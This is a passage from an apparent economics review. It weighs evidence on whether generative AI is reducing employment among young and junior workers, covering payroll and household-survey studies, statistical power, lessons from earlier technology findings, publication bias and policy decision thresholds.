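The table lists the main estimates for young or junior workers. Negative numbers mean that the more exposed group, or the group that adopted AI, did worse. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Study | Country and last data | Workers | Measure of AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford payroll study, November 2025 | US, September 2025 | 22–25 | Task ratings, top fifth against bottom | −15 log points |
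| Stanford payroll study, August 2026 | US, June 2026 | 22–25 | Same | −5.3 or −6.8 log points, depending on the firms included |
| Tucker | US, mid-2025 | 22–24 | Most exposed fifth of industries and states | −12% |
| Atkinson and Yamco | US, September 2025 | 20–24 | Task ratings, top third | Share fell from 16.4% to 15.5% |
| Bagnoli and colleagues | US and EU, October 2025 | Junior level | News-based score, top fifth against bottom | −5.3% (US), −4.0% (EU) |
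| Lodefalk and colleagues | Sweden, June 2025 | 22–25 | Benchmark index, top quarter against the rest | Average −1.0% (−1.4 to −0.6); latest −5.5% |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland, September 2025 | 22–30 | Task ratings, top fifth against bottom | No decline |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norway, February 2026 | 21–30 | Same | Average +2.1 log points (−2.2 to +6.5) |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norway, February 2026 | 22–25 | Same | Average −3 log points (−15.0 to +7.9); latest −35 |
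| Facius and Iacono | Norway, March 2025 | 22–25 | Exposed occupations | Negative, small, not significant |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US | Junior level | Adopters against other firms | −9 to −10% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, two years after ChatGPT | Workers in 11 occupations | Users and adopting workplaces against others | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

The number of studies that found a decline is a poor summary of the evidence, because the American studies all describe the same labour market. Many of the others reuse the Stanford team's task ratings, starting month and regression, so they cannot show whether those choices were good.

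### What a mixed record can mean

The raw decline in the original study is unlikely to be an error, because Tucker's results show that it appears in government records as well as ADP's. The adjusted estimate of −15 log points is more doubtful, since the Stanford team's revision cut it by more than half. The revision also makes the other countries look less different. The newer American estimates, the latest Swedish figure and the results from online profiles all lie between about −4 and −7. This agreement is partly luck, because the studies use different comparison groups and the Swedish and online-profile results have serious weaknesses. Still, a decline of about 5% within firms fits more of the evidence than a decline of 15%.

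The effect could also be real in the United States but smaller elsewhere. Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that employment protection explains Finland's result, because American firms can hire and fire more freely. But the American gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and laws against dismissal do not stop firms from leaving vacancies empty. Such laws may even make firms more cautious about hiring beginners. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that AI exposure reduced job adverts more where protection was stricter. Kauhanen and Rouvinen also acknowledge that Denmark has weak protection but no visible effect of adoption.

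Differences in AI use do not explain the pattern well either. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15%. If use alone determined the effect, Norway should have been among the first European countries to show it. Hernæs and Kostøl suggest instead that interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and young people's career choices may have distorted the results differently in each country. In that case, the estimates could differ even if AI had the same effect everywhere.

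Timing is a more promising explanation. The American decline became clear in 2024, and the Norwegian one, if it is real, began in the spring of 2025. A delay of about a year would mean that Facius and Iacono's data ended too soon to show a decline and that the Danish study mostly covered years before one would have begun. A delay fits the Finnish result less well, because those data run to September 2025 and show no sign of a decline.

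Low statistical power probably explains much of the disagreement. The Norwegian estimate for ages 22 to 25 has a standard error of about 6 log points. If the true decline were also 6 log points, a study with that standard error would find a statistically significant fall less than one time in five. Two such studies could easily disagree about significance even if the true decline were the same in both countries.

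Using American exposure scores weakens the tests further, because researchers in Finland and Norway had to match ratings of American occupations to their own countries' job codes. In Finland, 923 American occupations became 410, and in Norway more than half of the scores involve an imperfect match. If exposed jobs declined by 10% and other jobs did not change, but a fifth of the jobs in each group belonged in the other, the group labelled exposed would fall by 8% and the other by 2%. The measured gap would then be 6 points instead of 10.

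Hernæs and Kostøl run a public dashboard of Norwegian data that adds new records every month, which could help distinguish between some of these explanations fairly soon. If the recent gap among 22- to 25-year-olds is noise, it should shrink as data accumulates. If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, but a year later than in the United States, the gap should persist, spread beyond programmers and appear in the wider group aged 21 to 30.

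## Household surveys that find no effect, and what they can rule out

The best-known American evidence that AI has not changed employment also has weak statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Most of this evidence comes from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Several groups have searched it for job losses, and most found no clear effect overall, but they measured different things and rarely said how large an effect they could have missed.

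### What the trackers found

The Budget Lab at Yale studied the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Its first report, in October 2025, compared the 33 months since ChatGPT's release with the years after computers and the internet came into commercial use. The mix had changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers also found no sign that unemployed people increasingly came from exposed occupations. Writing for Brookings, they said their method might miss small, early effects but would detect widespread disruption.

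The lab's May 2026 report, by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn, included a more formal test. According to Meng and Chen, the test compared the average employment share of exposed occupations with that of a weighted set of other occupations, and the difference was close to zero.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in a report for the Economic Innovation Group, looked mainly at unemployment. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five exposure scores. With two, both produced by language models, unemployment rose by 0.2 or 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

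Researchers at SIEPR later used the same code to extend the series into 2026. By then the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. They conclude that unemployment is not rising faster among exposed workers. That is true of the whole period, but if both reports start from the same point, the rate for the most exposed group rose by 0.47 points after early 2025, while the rate for the least exposed group fell slightly. Neither report gives a margin of error, so the recent difference could be noise.

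Chandar's *Tracking Employment Changes in AI-Exposed Jobs* (2025) tracked employment instead of unemployment in the survey, and also found little overall change. Chandar has since written that this result made him expect AI to have a minimal effect at most, until he and his colleagues saw the ADP payroll records. He had learned little about young workers from the survey because its samples were small. His two findings are compatible, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report no economy-wide job losses in the payroll data.

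Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations had no measured exposure. The gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so the economists could also count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job. About 2% started one in unexposed occupations each month throughout, but in exposed occupations the rate fell by about half a percentage point from 2024, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

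Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14% as only just statistically significant. Young people who did not start an exposed job may have stayed where they were, taken another kind of job or gone back to study. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than whether someone has a job.

Other reassuring figures are weaker evidence. CFO Dive reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4.05% between 2019 and 2024. More than half of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so employment could have fallen afterward and still shown growth over the whole period.

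### How the same survey can show a decline

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same household survey and found a large decline among workers under 30. They had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the years before chatbots to the arrival of AI agents. They tested whether employment grew more slowly in occupations whose ratings had risen more, comparing occupations whose workers had a similar mix of age, sex, race, education and region.

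The table gives the change in employment, in log points, for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Workers | First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | Three-year changes ending before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.9 (1.5) | +0.5 (1.3) |
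| Under 30 | −8.2 (1.9) | −0.7 (2.1) |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 (2.6) | −1.3 (2.3) |
| Under 30, with a degree | −2.9 (3.5) | −1.4 (3.1) |

The estimate for all workers, like those from the trackers, is not statistically significant. But people under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so a fall of 8.2 points among them would lower the total by about 2 points, almost exactly the estimate in the first row. A study that reported only the first row would have missed a substantial decline among workers under 30.

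The choice of exposure score does not explain why Dominski and colleagues found a decline when others did not. When they replaced their score with the 2023 task ratings, the decline among workers under 30 grew to 10.3 points. When they used a later score by Felten and colleagues, the decline was 9.2 points. Felten and colleagues also produced the score that Eckhardt and Goldschlag mainly used.

The choice of outcome matters more. Dominski and colleagues counted people in work, whereas Eckhardt and Goldschlag and the Anthropic economists looked mainly at unemployment. None of them found a rise in young people's unemployment; Dominski and colleagues estimated a change of −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.30. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so its unemployment rates for exposed occupations, like unemployment claims, miss people who were never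 hired into those occupations. Unemployment did rise by 0.55 points among graduates of all ages in more exposed occupations, which the broader comparisons did not show.

The estimated decline also depends on the period compared. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show a decline of only 3 to 5% among workers under 30. The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is −3.2 points and not significant, and the estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is −8.2. Most of the trackers' published results end before this change. But the headline figure uses only two quarters of data, and another design that uses every quarter since the start of 2023 gives about −5.

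The finding holds up fairly well under other analytical choices. Controlling for remote work shrinks it to between −7.6 and −4.4 points, and the smallest of these estimates is not significant. Without employment weights, it is −10.4 points. By contrast, Meng and Chen's estimate for young workers from this survey nearly vanished under different weights. The payroll study had also singled out young workers in exposed jobs before the 2026 data existed, so Dominski and colleagues were less free than most researchers to search for a group that showed a decline.

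Office and administrative support occupations account for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter, while computer and mathematical occupations account for 2%. The pattern is similar in Chandar's tracking paper, where customer service shrank and software development grew. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where young people's employment did better than expected. As in the payroll data, some of the gap reflects growth in the comparison group.

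### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A null result can be compatible with a large effect, as the American Community Survey's estimate for young workers was. In a 2020 paper, the economist Alberto Abadie distinguished whether a result is statistically significant from whether it is informative, which depends on the effects that its interval excludes. With an estimate of 0%, an official can conclude that large job losses are unlikely if the interval runs from −1% to +1%, but not if it runs from −10% to +10%.

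A related measure is the smallest effect a study can detect, conventionally defined as the true effect that would produce a significant result 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to pass the threshold.

The next table applies this rule to several American null results. The last three rows use Meng and Chen's re-estimates of the published comparisons, with standard errors calculated from the width of their intervals.

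| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, Dominski and colleagues' design | −1.9 log points per standard deviation | −4.7 to +1.0 | 4.1 |
| Employment, Budget Lab comparison, to early 2026 | +1.3 log points | −5.0 to +7.6 | 9.0 |
| Employment, most against least exposed quarter of occupations, to early 2025 | +0.6 log points | −4.9 to +6.3 | 8.0 |
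| Unemployment, most exposed quarter against unexposed workers | +0.21 percentage points | −0.15 to +0.58 | 0.5 |

These studies do rule out some large effects. If employment in exposed occupations had fallen 10% behind the rest by early 2026, the Budget Lab comparison would probably have shown it. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the smallest rise in unemployment they could detect is roughly 1 percentage point. They note that a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession would double the rate among their most exposed workers from 3% to 6%, and they find no increase close to that size.

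Unemployment is a poor guide to slower job losses, though, because people do not stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen put the chance of leaving unemployment in a given month at 45%, whether by finding work or by giving up the search. Suppose AI eliminates one job in every 1,000 each month for 39 months, and everyone affected becomes unemployed. At any time, about 1/0.45 = 2.2 of every 1,000 workers would be unemployed as a result. By the end, 3.9% of the original jobs would be gone, but the unemployment rate would be only 0.2 percentage points higher. None of the comparisons above could reliably detect an increase that small.

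### Could the tests detect job losses from saved time?

Meng and Chen tested the null results against a deliberately extreme case, in which employers reduce employment by the full share of work hours that AI saves. They took that share from the surveys by Bick and his co-authors. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2%. In the extreme case, an employer with 1,000 workers would have 14 to 22 fewer.

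These amounts are small even though, according to SIEPR, more than 40% of workers use AI at work. The share of hours matters because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but saves an employer almost nothing.

Their first test used the government's survey of employers, which counts jobs in each occupation. They related employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 to Anthropic's measure of exposure, which reflects what people actually use Claude for. They compared occupations within the same broad group and adjusted for wages.

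For each standard deviation of exposure, employment grew by 0.0069 log points less, or about 0.7%, with a standard error of 0.0076. The largest decline inside the 95% interval is therefore

0.0069 + 1.96 × 0.0076 = 0.0218.

Anthropic's measure runs from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.180. Dividing by that figure gives the largest decline compatible with the data for a full unit of exposure:

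0.0218 / 0.180 = 0.121.

In the extreme case, employers turn every saved hour into lost employment. The matching figure for that case is the average time saved divided by average exposure. Few people used generative AI at work in 2022, so the average saving over the whole period was only about 1% of hours. Average exposure was about 0.13. Meng and Chen calculate a range of 0.068 to 0.079, which is well below 0.121, so the data cannot rule out the extreme case.

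Per standard deviation, the extreme case would lower employment by 1.2 to 1.4%, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 2.2%. Even if the extreme case were true, a study with this standard error would find a statistically significant decline less than half the time.

The null result also depends on comparing occupations within the same broad group. Without that restriction, employment fell by 2.7% per standard deviation, with an interval from −4.1% to −1.3%. But the same regression for 2016 to 2019 gives −1.6%, which is not quite significant, so part of this decline may continue an older trend.

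The second test used the household survey and the Budget Lab's comparison. It measured how much employment falls for each unit of work time that people do with AI. Workers save about 0.36 hours for every hour they use AI, so the extreme case corresponds to a response of 0.36. The largest response inside the 95% interval is 0.39, so again the data cannot rule out the extreme case. Nor can they rule it out in a comparison based on Chandar's, where the largest response is 0.45 and the extreme case is 0.35.

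The Budget Lab comparison only narrowly fails to exclude the extreme case, and that result is fragile. The extreme case, a response of 0.36, would put employment in exposed occupations about 4.6 log points behind, and the interval ends at −5.0. A 90% interval from the same data would end at roughly −4.0 and exclude it. One version that removes an earlier trend did exclude it until Meng and Chen increased the number of random draws behind the interval from 499 to nearly two million. They also acknowledge that they chose which occupations to include, how to match job codes and how to weight them after they knew the relevant results.

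### The assumptions behind the calculation

The most doubtful assumption is that hours of AI use rise in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen found a relationship only 0.23 times as steep as that, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. Broad groups may be a poor guide to individual occupations, but if the same slope held for them, the tests would be weaker than the main calculation suggests, because more and less exposed workers would differ much less in how much time AI saves them. The extreme case would then create a gap of only about 0.23 × 4.6 = 1.1 log points in the Budget Lab comparison, which has almost no chance of detecting a gap that small.

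The calculation also assumes that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, and that nothing else linked to exposure changed employment. Demand for exposed work could have grown for other reasons and hidden job losses, or displaced workers could have moved into less exposed jobs, in which case the gap would overstate the losses. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down. If people overstate the savings, the extreme case is smaller than calculated and even harder to rule out.

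None of this is evidence that AI has eliminated jobs. Both re-estimates from the household survey are slightly positive, and the one from the employer survey is small. Employers can also use saved time to produce more, or leave it to their staff, rather than cut jobs. Meng and Chen's result is about the strength of the tests, which are too weak for these null results to prove that AI has eliminated no jobs.

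### What would make a null result informative

The employer survey's standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64% for its interval to exclude the extreme case, assuming the estimate did not change. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so this would take four to eight times as many observations. But the observations are occupations, and the country does not have thousands more of them. Interviewing more employers would reduce the error in each occupation's job count, but occupations would still grow at different rates for many ordinary reasons.

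Waiting may help more, because the effect grows as people use AI more. The extreme case in the employer data reflects an average saving of about 1% of hours. If the saving had been 2.2% throughout, the top of the recent range, the figure for the extreme case would have been about 0.165 instead of 0.068 to 0.079, and the same estimate and standard error would have ruled it out. But the standard error might also grow, because longer comparisons give other influences more time to make occupations diverge.

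Better data on hours of AI use would remove the need to guess how use varies between occupations. Meng and Chen want the trackers to publish those hours by occupation, how they vary with exposure, and the weights used in each employment comparison. The data on hours would have to cover the same people as the employment data, since a survey of all workers aged 18 to 64 cannot show how much time AI saves 23-year-old receptionists.

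## How earlier first findings about technology and jobs fared

Economists have more years of data on earlier technologies than on generative AI. They published early estimates of how much computers raised pay, how many jobs automation threatened and how many jobs industrial robots eliminated. Most of these estimates shrank when other economists re-examined them, though not always because the first researchers had made a mistake.

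### Computers, pencils and pay

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1991) asked whether Americans earned more because they used a computer at work. He compared the hourly pay of computer users with that of other workers, using Current Population Survey data on about 13,300 workers in October 1984 and a similar number in October 1989. The table shows how the pay gap shrank as he added controls.

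| Controls | Pay gap, 1984 | Pay gap, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, plus 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| The same, but with 44 narrower occupations | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus 48 industries | 9.0% | 11.4% |

In the published version of 1993, Krueger put the pay premium for using a computer at 10 to 15%. He knew that employers might give computers to people who would have earned more anyway, but he argued that the spread of computers counted against this explanation. The share of workers using one rose from 24.6% to 37.4% in five years. If the first users had been the ablest workers, the newcomers should have lowered users' average pay and narrowed the gap, yet it widened slightly. But pay for skill in general was rising fast in the 1980s, which could have widened the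 gap even if computers had no effect on pay. Krueger also found the highest premium among people who used their computers for e-mail, probably because senior executives used it.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, ran the same kind of regression on three German surveys that also asked about other tools. In the 1991–92 survey, computer users earned about 17 log points more than similar workers. People who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who sat down to work, earned roughly 10 to 15 log points more. Using a pencil surely does not raise pay by that much. People in well-paid office jobs were more likely to use pencils and to sit down to work, and the regression could not show that computers were any different. *Computers and the Wage Structure* also questioned Krueger's figure, because it was as large as the return to about two years of schooling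 and learning to use a computer at work seldom takes that long.

Later research partly revised the critique. In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) repeated the analysis with the 1998–99 round of the German survey. The pencil premium was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the computer premium was still around 15%. In the version published a year later, Spitz-Oener gave a range of 8 to 15% and argued that computers had shifted people's work towards analysis and dealing with others, which employers pay more for. Calculators and sitting down still carried significant premiums, so the original problem remained. But DiNardo and Pischke had never proved that the computer premium was zero, though many economists read their paper as if they had, and according to Spitz-Oener, research on the question more or less stopped.

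The same weakness affects comparisons between workers or firms that use AI and those that don't, because somebody decided who would get the tool. One check is to run the same analysis on something that could not have had the effect, as Facius and Iacono did in Norway with a false starting date.

### From 47% of jobs to 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Together with machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in 70 of 702 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict these judgements from nine traits that make work hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The model gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being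 automatable, and they counted those above 70% as high risk.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, which it did well. This showed that their judgements were consistent but could not show whether they were right.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities and 70% threshold but estimated the risk for individual jobs instead of whole occupations. They used an international survey of workers' tasks, estimated how the probabilities related to those tasks and other characteristics, and predicted a new probability for each worker. This lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk to 9%. For Germany, they found 12%, compared with 59% in an earlier study that used whole occupations.

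Bookkeeping clerks show how this happens. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a probability of 98%, so every clerk counted as high risk. But only 24% of these clerks work without either group work or face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. Suppose those 24% have a probability of 90% and the rest have 60% (both figures are invented). The average is then

0.24 × 90 + 0.76 × 60 = 67%.

The average has fallen from 98% to 67%, while the share of clerks above the threshold has fallen from 100% to 24%. A fixed threshold exaggerates the change, as it did when Henseke and colleagues counted highly exposed British jobs.

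The 9% is an imperfect correction, though, because it still depends on the 70 hand-made labels. Predictions from a regression also tend to cluster near the middle, so fewer jobs would pass a high threshold even if the survey answers contained little information about automation. Arntz and colleagues did find fewer very high and very low values than Frey and Osborne.

Neither figure was a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but many readers took the 47% as a forecast. Michael Handel, for example, described it in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear in 20 years.

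Nothing like the predicted job losses has happened so far. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covered 21 countries over about a decade, and employment grew in all of them. It grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, so the risk ranking seems to have been somewhat informative even though the jobs did not vanish. The United States had 170.0 million jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), up from 150.9 million in 2008.

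Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs by risk also looks less accurate now. They expected automation to reach drivers, factory workers and office clerks first, and put most jobs in computing, education and the arts in the low-risk group. Office work is still near the top of current exposure scores, but computer occupations are now among the most exposed and construction among the least. Fortune (2023) reported that Frey and Osborne had revisited their paper to ask whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

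### Industrial robots

The best-known estimate for robots comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*. They compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, using each area's mix of industries to predict how many robots arrived there. In the first version (2017), they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. In the published version (2020), they estimated a national effect of 0.2 points, near the bottom of that range, and a 0.42% fall in wages.

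Each extra robot reduced employment by about six jobs in the area that installed it, but by only about 3.3 in the country as a whole, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. The national figure therefore depends on a model of trade between areas as well as on the data. Similarly, studies that compare more and less exposed occupations measure relative job losses, which can differ from the total loss.

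*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. These findings need not contradict the American result. When a car plant cuts staff, nearby shops lose customers, and comparing areas captures those losses, which comparing industries mostly misses. The results could also differ because most of the 17 countries were European.

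Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) removed one of these differences by applying a local design much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's to Germany. Robots reduced manufacturing employment there, but new service jobs made up for the whole loss. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs, but there were fewer openings for young people entering the labour market. This is the closest precedent for the claim about AI and beginners, and it shows that a technology can hurt young people's job prospects while total employment stays the same.

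A meta-analysis by Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), which combined estimates from many studies, found that the average effect of robots on employment and wages was close to zero. That average mixes countries, industries and firms, so it is weak evidence that the American estimate is wrong, but better evidence that it doesn't apply everywhere.

### Why published effects tend to shrink

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish a result because it is striking or statistically significant. It makes published effects too large on average, even if every analysis is honest. Suppose AI lowers young people's employment by 6 log points and many teams each run a study with a standard error of 6, like the Norwegian estimate for ages 22 to 25. To be significant, an estimate must show a fall of at least

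1.96 × 6 = 11.8 points,

nearly twice the true effect. About 17% of the studies would get such a result, and their average would be about 15 points. If only those appeared in print, the literature would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.5, and later studies would seem to show it shrinking.

This example is fairly typical of economics. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017) examined 159 areas of research, covering more than 6,700 studies and 64,000 estimates. For each area, they calculated an average that gave more weight to precise estimates and treated it as the true effect. The typical study had an 18% chance or less of detecting that effect. Nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of four or more. The method assumes that each area has one true effect. If AI affects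 employment more in one country than in another, some of the apparent exaggeration would be real variation between countries.

Camerer and colleagues (2016) directly measured how much effects shrink when experiments are repeated. They repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, with enough participants to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 (61%) gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size.

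Estimates shrink much less when researchers reanalyse the same data. An earlier version of the mass reproduction by Brodeur and colleagues reported that only 52% of re-estimated effects were smaller than the published ones, about what one would expect if increases and decreases were equally likely. An estimate inflated by chance in the sample stays inflated when someone else analyses the same sample. Results held up less often when the reanalysts changed the sample or the definition of the outcome. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

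The adjusted estimate in the Stanford payroll study shrank more than that record would lead one to expect, probably because the team changed how it handled occupation codes. Brodeur and colleagues mostly started from data sets the original researchers had already assembled, so they would often have missed mistakes or arbitrary choices made before that stage.

### Publication bias in research on generative AI

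A common test for publication bias compares precise and imprecise studies. Without bias, the imprecise estimates should scatter on both sides of the precise ones. If nearly all the imprecise estimates are larger, some small or negative results probably went unpublished.

The ranges that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give for gains in output summarise published results and are not a pooled estimate corrected for selective publication. The lower gains in field experiments could reflect less selective publication, but ordinary jobs also contain more work that AI can't speed up. Even a large experiment can be prone to this bias. In the combined trial at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, the standard error was so large that any estimated gain below about 20% would not have been statistically significant, and the published gain was 26%.

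Publication bias may be weaker here than in most of economics, because surprising results also attract attention. METR's published finding that AI slowed programmers down became one of the most widely discussed results in the field. In research on employment, the bias could go either way, since both reports that AI is taking jobs and reports that it isn't have an audience.

### Why these rates are only a rough guide

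Multiplying the 26% gain among developers by the 66% from Camerer and colleagues gives 17%. That may be a sensible estimate for the tools in those trials, but it is a poor one for newer tools. The laboratory experiments measured fairly stable features of human behaviour, whereas AI tools keep changing, as they did between METR's two trials.

The payroll studies also have different weaknesses from a small experiment. They cover millions of workers, so a lucky sample is less of a danger than a confounder or a badly coded job title, either of which can make an effect look too small as easily as too large. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the pencil study and the 47% estimate partly for the arguments they caused, and are less likely to remember early estimates that later work confirmed.

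Some early findings underestimated technology's effects. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but from the mid-1990s American productivity growth roughly doubled for about a decade. Official employment projections can also underestimate technology's effects. Handel's article compares the government's projections for 2008 to 2018 with actual employment in 27 occupations that writers on automation had named as vulnerable.

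| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| The vulnerable occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exactly right, but the projected changes for these four occupations, though in the right direction, were far too small. Some of the programmers may have moved into jobs titled software developer. Similarly, a study could correctly find little change across all exposed occupations and still miss large changes in some of them.

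An accurate finding can become outdated. Translators were often cited as an occupation that machines would replace, but in 2018 the occupation was growing, which seemed a good reason to dismiss the warnings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation has since fallen by 20 to 50% on online freelance markets.

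## What standard of evidence a decision needs

Officials have to decide what to do about AI and jobs before economists know which early findings will last. They don't need to believe a finding to act on it. How much evidence they need depends on the downsides of the action and what it might prevent. Someone might take an umbrella for a 30% chance of rain but want a much worse forecast before cancelling an outdoor wedding. Researchers, by contrast, usually hold every claim to the same standard, such as a p-value below 0.05.

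### The action threshold

Suppose there is a probability p that AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, and that this would cause a loss of B if nobody did anything. A policy that costs C would prevent the whole loss. Without the policy, the expected loss is p × B. With it, the cost is C whether or not the effect is real. The policy is therefore worthwhile if

p × B > C, or p > C/B.

A policy is worth its cost when the probability that the effect is real exceeds the action threshold, C/B, where C is the policy's cost and B is the loss it would prevent. If the loss would be 100, the threshold is 0.25 for a policy that costs 25 and 0.75 for one that costs 75.

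Officials can't compare a p-value directly with this threshold. A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean the effect has a 95% chance of being real, because it doesn't account for how plausible the effect was before the study or how often a real effect would produce such a result.

The following example, with invented numbers, includes both. An official starts with a probability of 0.30 that AI is reducing the hiring of beginners. A new study then finds a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. The official thinks such a study had a 60% chance of finding a gap if AI is reducing hiring, and a 20% chance if it isn't, since interest rates or luck could also produce one. The finding is therefore three times as likely if the effect is real. Multiplying the odds by three gives

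0.30/0.70 × 3 = 1.29, and 1.29/(1 + 1.29) = 0.56.

A multiverse analysis then shows that the gap appears in only some of the defensible specifications. Researchers can find a gap like that fairly easily even when AI has no effect, so the official raises the chance of such a finding in that case from 20% to 40%. The finding is now only 1.5 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, and the probability that the effect is real falls to 0.39.

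| Policy | Threshold | No study (0.30) | Robust finding (0.56) | Fragile finding (0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 25 | 0.25 | Act | Act | Act |
| Costs 50 | 0.50 | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| Costs 75 | 0.75 | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

Whether the finding is robust changes the decision only for the policy that costs 50. The cheap policy was worthwhile before the study, and the expensive one would need a finding seven times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. An official considering only those two policies could ignore the argument about specifications.

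The starting probability matters as much as the study, so two people can agree about every study and still disagree about what to do. An official who began at 0.10 would reach 0.25 with the robust finding, exactly the threshold for the cheap policy, but only 0.14 with the fragile one. That official would therefore adopt even the cheap policy only if the finding were robust.

### What has to be true for a policy to pay off

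The example treats the effect as either real or not, but its size also matters. When the Stanford team revised its payroll study, the adjusted decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell from 11.7 to 5.3 log points. If the loss in the example is proportional to that decline, the loss falls from 100 to about 45, and the threshold for the policy costing 25 rises from 0.25 to 0.55. That policy would then only just pass with the robust finding and fail with the fragile one.

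The threshold also depends on how well the policy works. A policy that prevents only half of the loss has twice the threshold of one that prevents all of it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often propose retraining for displaced workers, but that studies of its effectiveness have mixed results. Further research on whether AI caused the decline would not show whether retraining helps.

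How much the cause matters depends on the policy. A subsidy for hiring beginners could help whether the cause is AI, interest rates or remote work, so the case for it rests mainly on evidence that young people are struggling. Iscenko and Curto Millet reject AI as the main explanation for the payroll findings, but they still describe young workers' difficulties as "palpable and distressing". A tax on software that replaces staff makes sense only if AI is responsible. An official could reasonably cite the payroll gap in support of the subsidy but consider it too weak to support the tax.

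### When it pays to wait

Officials can also wait for better data. Suppose the policy costs 50, the probability that the effect is real is 0.56, and another year of data would show whether it is. If the effect is real, waiting would let 20 of the 100 in losses happen. The table shows the expected gain from each choice relative to never acting.

| Choice | Gain if the effect is real | Gain if it is not | Expected gain |
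|---|---|---|---|
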